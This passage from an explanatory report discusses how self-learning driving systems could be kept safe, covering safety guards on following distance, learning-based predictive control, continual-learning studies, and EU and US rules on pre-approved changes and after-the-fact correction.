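d*s*/d*t* ≥ −α*s*

This lets the margin shrink, but more and more slowly as it gets close to zero. With α at 0.5 per second, it may shrink at a rate of no more than half its current size per second. A margin that starts above zero therefore never falls below it. Solving for the car's acceleration *a*, with the leader at a steady speed or any other speed *v*₁, gives

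*a* ≤ (*v*₁ − *v* + α(*d* − *Tv*)) / *T*

Suppose the car is travelling at 25 metres per second, 45 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 22, and the required headway is 1.5 seconds. The margin is 7.5 metres, and the car may accelerate at no more than 0.5 metres per second squared. If the learned controller commands an acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, the guard reduces it to 0.5. If the gap is 39 metres, with the speeds unchanged, the limit is −1.5, so the car has to brake at least that hard.

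This proof holds however the learned controller changes, but only if the brakes can always deliver the deceleration the inequality requires. If the leader has slowed to 10 metres per second while the car is still doing 25 at the minimum gap of 37.5 metres, the car would have to brake at 10 metres per second squared, more than most cars can manage. A practical guard therefore has to include stopping distances, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) does. It must also get the gap from sensors and software that don't learn. Otherwise the car could learn to overlook a motorcycle, and the guard would calculate a safe gap to the lorry beyond it.

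Learning-based predictive control puts the safety limit into the planning itself. Many times a second, the controller predicts the car's movement over the next few moments, chooses the best sequence of commands and carries out the first. It predicts the next state from

*x*′ = *f*(*x*, *u*) + *g*(*x*, *u*)

where *x* is the current state, *u* the command, *f* a fixed physical model and *g* a correction learned from the model's past errors. The learning method also estimates the uncertainty σ of its prediction. To stay on the road, the controller can require

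|*y*| + 2σ ≤ *w*

where *y* is the predicted distance from the centre line and *w* the distance at which the car would leave the permitted area. With *w* at 1.5 metres and σ at 0.3, the car may plan to go 0.9 metres from the centre. Once it has learned enough to reduce σ to 0.1, it may use 1.3 metres. It gains freedom only as its predictions improve, provided that its estimate of the uncertainty is right.

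Kabzan, Hewing and colleagues (2019) tested a controller of this type on a full-size driverless race car in *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Racing*. As it drove, the car improved its model of its own motion using only 300 stored data points, which it kept updating with the most informative ones. Its lap times fell by 10%, and it continued to drive safely. This is good evidence that a real car can learn about its tyres and steering at speed. However, the track had no pedestrians or oncoming traffic, and the car's perception system did not learn during the drive.

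*Continuous Improvement of Self-Driving Cars Using Dynamic Confidence-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applies a conventional check to learned driving decisions. A default driving policy controls the car until the data show, with enough confidence, that a learned policy would do better. In simulation and on an experimental vehicle, the combination matched or outperformed the default at every stage of learning. The result depends on how the developers score driving, and there is no accepted measure of good driving. Confidence also requires experience, so the default policy stays in control in the rarest situations, where an improvement would be most welcome.

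A guard limits what learning can achieve. If it forbids every swerve because it can't verify one, the car will never learn to swerve around a child, even when the next lane is empty. In the near future, a learning car would probably make only small improvements, such as smoother braking or a better line through a bend, within limits that a conventional system sets.

### What research on continual learning has tested

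Continual learning means training a model on new experience without catastrophic forgetting, the loss of what it learned before. Common remedies are to mix old examples into the new training, penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, or give each new task its own small part of the network.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used the first remedy in *H2C*, a method for predicting how road users will move. Their network trains again on a small selection of earlier examples while it learns from new locations. On recorded traffic, this reduced forgetting by about 23% on average. The test measured prediction accuracy, and no car used the predictions to drive. Average error can also fall while predictions for one group become dangerously worse. If cyclists make up 2% of road users, their average error could triple from 1 metre to 3 while the average for all road users falls from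 1 metre to 0.9.

*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) changes an end-to-end planner's weights during use. It measures how much the planner's candidate paths disagree, then uses data from the preceding moments to make a single adjustment that reduces the disagreement. The benchmark tests safety to some extent by scoring collisions and time to collision, and the planner improved on time to collision and on the overall score. However, the benchmark simulates only a few seconds at a time, and other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. Reducing disagreement could also make the planner more certain of the wrong path, for example when most candidate paths fail to avoid a road worker and only a few go around him.

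Other work prepares models for new conditions before they reach the road. In *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2025) propose adapting a general driving model first to a country's laws and customs, then to a vehicle's sensors and dynamics. They argue that noticing a change in conditions matters more in practice than classifying it. Their concept is for developers and leaves open questions to later research. The German project that Klöss and colleagues describe also concentrates on developers' updates. It produced tools for detecting drift in the data and for testing updates in "shadow mode", where new software runs without controlling the car, as well as formal safety contracts that state the conditions in which a component's guarantees apply. A self-learning car could use all of these to test its own changes, but the project's four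 industrial demonstrations were about delivering updates safely and more quickly.

None of these studies shows that a car can keep learning on public roads for months without becoming more dangerous in some situation it used to handle. Showing this would require repeating safety tests in closed-loop simulation after every stage of learning, including tests of whether the car has kept its earlier skills with each group of road users.

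### Changes agreed in advance

The law could also treat a self-learning system as one approved design if the approval covers its future changes. The EU's AI Act has such a provision for high-risk AI systems, which normally need a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under *Article 43*, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. *Recital 128* describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and adds that the first assessment must have covered the changes.

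A provider could easily write such a plan for the headway function. It would give the permitted range of 1.3 to 2.5 seconds, the data the car may learn from, the largest change per week and the conditions for returning to the factory setting. For a neural network, nobody can list the future weights, so the provider would have to define the permitted changes in behaviour and a test for them. The car would then need a reliable verifier to run that test.

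The provision doesn't apply directly to cars, which come under the product laws listed in Section B of the act's Annex I. Under the act as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), only Article 6(1) (the classification rule), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to high-risk AI in those products, so Article 43 does not. The articles on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under an authority's supervision, apply only once the product laws have incorporated the act's requirements for high-risk systems.

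*Article 109* and *Article 107*, also in the European Commission's edition, require the Commission to take the act's technical requirements "into account" when it adopts certain rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Those requirements are in Section 2 of the act's third chapter. The provision on pre-determined changes is in Article 43, which is in Section 5, so the Commission could copy it into vehicle law, but these two articles don't oblige it to.

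The 2026 amendment also clarifies which functions are safety components. AI is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it serves only convenience or performance and has no bearing on safety. A cruise control that learns to keep a shorter gap would seem to fall into the stricter category of safety components, even if its maker calls it a "comfort" function.

The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not specify how precisely the provider must foresee a change. Even for medical devices, which the act covers more directly than vehicles, Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based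 medical devices in the EU* finds the requirements for devices that keep learning unclear.

The United States has more practice with approving changes in advance for medical devices. Since December 2022, its law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. It can cover changes that software makes automatically as well as ones that people install. A manufacturer that follows the plan doesn't have to apply again for each change.

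This model is attractive for cars because the authority decides in advance what evidence a change needs. But many medical AI products advise a doctor, who can question a strange result, while a driverless car acts on its result within a fraction of a second. A plan for changes to its braking would need much tighter limits and a way to stop a bad change before the next journey.

A plan for self-learning systems should set limits on the effects of a change, whatever its purpose, because a description of the change may not reveal how it shifts risk. The UK government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) recommends, as a rule of thumb, a revised safety case report when a company extends what its system can do or changes priorities in a way that might shift risk between groups of road users. It would not require one for a change to path planning that saves energy. But a learned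 planner could save energy by braking less before it passes a cyclist, which would shift risk onto cyclists.

### Correction after the event

The least demanding method is to treat cars like human drivers, letting them learn freely and relying on police, other road users or an authority to correct mistakes later. The car needs no verifier on board, and its real driving is judged by the standards of the people affected.

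British policy already includes some of the necessary tools, though they apply to authorised systems in general. In a 2022 paper, the UK government recommended that companies report "notifiable events", including any incident for which a human driver could face a penalty. A regulator could then order changes to the vehicle, restrict where it drives or, in severe cases, withdraw its authorisation.

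An untested change may be on the road for a long time before anyone reports it. Suppose a car learns to roll through stop signs. It comes to ten a day, and someone reports one violation in 1,000. On average, the first report will come after 1,000 violations, or 100 days. If 50 cars learn the same habit, the first report will come after about two days, but it will identify only one of them. The company then has to find the other 49 among thousands of cars that no longer run the same software version.

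The UK government's paper also recommends designing vehicles so that the key decisions leading to a notifiable event can be explained. For a self-learning car, investigators would need the network's weights from the day of the event, and storing them is affordable. A network with 100 million weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 megabytes, so saving a copy every night would fill 73 gigabytes a year. Explaining why the network had learned the behaviour would be much harder, because the company would also have to keep the driving data it learned from.

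Outsiders notice only some kinds of mistake. A car that has learned to follow too closely may attract no complaint until the driver ahead brakes hard. Waymo's illegal passing of school buses was discovered largely because the buses carried cameras. Correcting mistakes afterwards is most useful where a fixed guard already prevents most collisions, since police and other road users can then notice violations of traffic rules that nobody thought to build into the guard.
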